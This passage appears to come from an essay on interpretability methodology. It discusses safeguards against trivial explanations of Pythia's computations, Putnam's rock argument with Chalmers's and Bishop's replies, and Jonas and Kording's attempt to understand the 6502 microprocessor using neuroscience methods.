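One response is to allow only linear conversions. The theorem then no longer applies. In the Pythia experiment, linear conversions came close to a perfect match only after the model had learned the task. But this restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly, and there is evidence that they store some nonlinearly. Even linear conversions were sometimes more accurate than the network itself, so they too may learn part of the task.

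Another safeguard is to test an explanation on inputs that differ systematically from those used to find it, as generalisation experiments do with sentences. The conversions in the Pythia experiment worked on new sentences containing names from the training set, but did poorly when all the names were new. A researcher who tested only with familiar names would have overestimated how much the algorithm explained.

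A third option is to prefer simpler conversions. As the largest Pythia model learned the task, simpler nonlinear conversions became enough for a perfect match. This suggests that the network had begun to perform computation that previously required a complicated conversion, though Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify this interpretation formally. They also know of no principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity. Researchers who use probes face the same problem when choosing between a linear probe and one with 1,000 hidden units.

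These safeguards are more convincing together than separately. If a simple conversion predicts the effects of swaps on new kinds of input, but fails on an untrained network of the same design, the conversion alone is unlikely to explain the correct predictions. The untrained network serves the same purpose as arbitrary labels do for a probe. Aryaman Arora and colleagues adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to interventions in 2024. Even if the conversion passes these tests, another algorithm might predict the same effects.

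### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem about physical objects in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states. Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) reconstructs the argument and replies to it.

Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock can be described as going through the same states as a machine that alternates between A and B. The rock is exposed to changing radiation and gravity, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Its range of states is *s*₁ in the first minute, *s*₂ in the second, and so on up to *s*₇. If A is defined as "*s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇" and B as "*s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆", the rock passes through A, B, A, B, A, B and A, just as the machine does. Other definitions would make it follow any other machine.

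A rock doesn't give a calculator's answers, so Putnam made a weaker claim about machines with inputs and outputs. He held that anything with the right outputs implements every machine that would produce them. If he was right, inferring internal structure from outputs would always succeed, but only because the conclusion would contain no information about the inside.

Chalmers answered that an object doesn't implement a machine just by matching the states that happened to occur. If the machine goes from A to B, the object must go to B whenever it is in A, however it got there. It must also behave correctly in states it never entered on that occasion. Putnam's definitions don't specify what the rock would have done if someone had warmed it at 12:03.

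This requirement is weaker than it seems, as Chalmers acknowledged. Suppose an object contains a clock that always advances in the same way and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting gives a different series of states, which is enough to represent every state of any machine without inputs. For machines with inputs, a dial and a complete record of past inputs are enough. For example, suppose one machine always outputs 0, and another tests whether each number it receives is prime but also always outputs 0. If the first has a dial and keeps a complete record of its inputs, it counts as implementing the second, even though it never tests whether a number is prime.

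A transformer almost surely has something like this record, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that its activations determine the prompt. Sutter and colleagues' proof depends on the same property.

Chalmers therefore proposed describing a machine's state as a set of separate parts. Each part must correspond to its own region of the object, the parts must be able to vary independently, and the object must behave correctly for every combination of their values. Each part of a contrived implementation would then have to store a record of all the parts. With three parts, the implementation would triple in size at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size, so no real object could do this for long. Chalmers conceded that such a system is still logically possible, and suggested that a better definition might require one uniform mechanism for each kind of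 transition.

He also noted that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since computers can move a value around in memory. The requirement is even harder to meet in neural networks, because two variables can share the same neurons. Allowing linear conversions solves this, but allowing arbitrary ones removes the constraint altogether. Chalmers had already observed that with arbitrary global mappings, we lose the sense that a system works through the interaction of independent parts.

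In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Mark Bishop replied to Chalmers with a weaker version of Putnam's claim. Bishop argued only that, over a limited period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the series of states the automaton goes through as it runs a program. This may matter for Putnam and Chalmers's debate over whether having a mind consists in running the right program. It matters less for the study of internal representations, because a trace doesn't show what would happen if an input or an internal state were different. An investigator who says that a machine carries digits, for example, is making a claim about sums the machine has not yet done.

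### A processor that engineers understand

In most studies of brains and large networks, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip used in early home computers. They simulated the chip as it started three video games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) and tracked the state of each of its 3,510 transistors.

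They first disabled one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the other 385 affected only some of the games, and in some cases only one. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need while starting and another did not, so it would be a mistake to call any of them *Donkey Kong* transistors. The intervention correctly showed which transistors were necessary, but not what they did.

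Recording activity was also misleading. Some transistors switched on much more often when the most recent pixel on the screen had a certain brightness. Jonas and Kording illustrated five of these transistors and knew that none was directly related to brightness. A probe could use such transistors to predict the brightness, but the chip doesn't use them to represent it.

Other methods revealed signals that the chip does use. The researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns over time, and some of these closely followed the chip's clock or the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But identifying these signals did not explain how the chip processes information.

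Jonas and Kording warned against generalising too quickly from a processor to a brain. They studied only the start of each game and could not play any, so they did not observe much of what the chip can do. They thought disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Starting a game involves so many operations that losing any of them can have the same visible effect.

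They suggested that researchers might find an adder by looking for one specifically, if they understood binary encoding and could control the inputs and outputs of one region of the chip. For example, researchers could supply pairs of binary digits and predict when a particular wire should carry a 1. They could then change the signal on that wire and check whether the next digit of the sum changed according to the rule for carrying.
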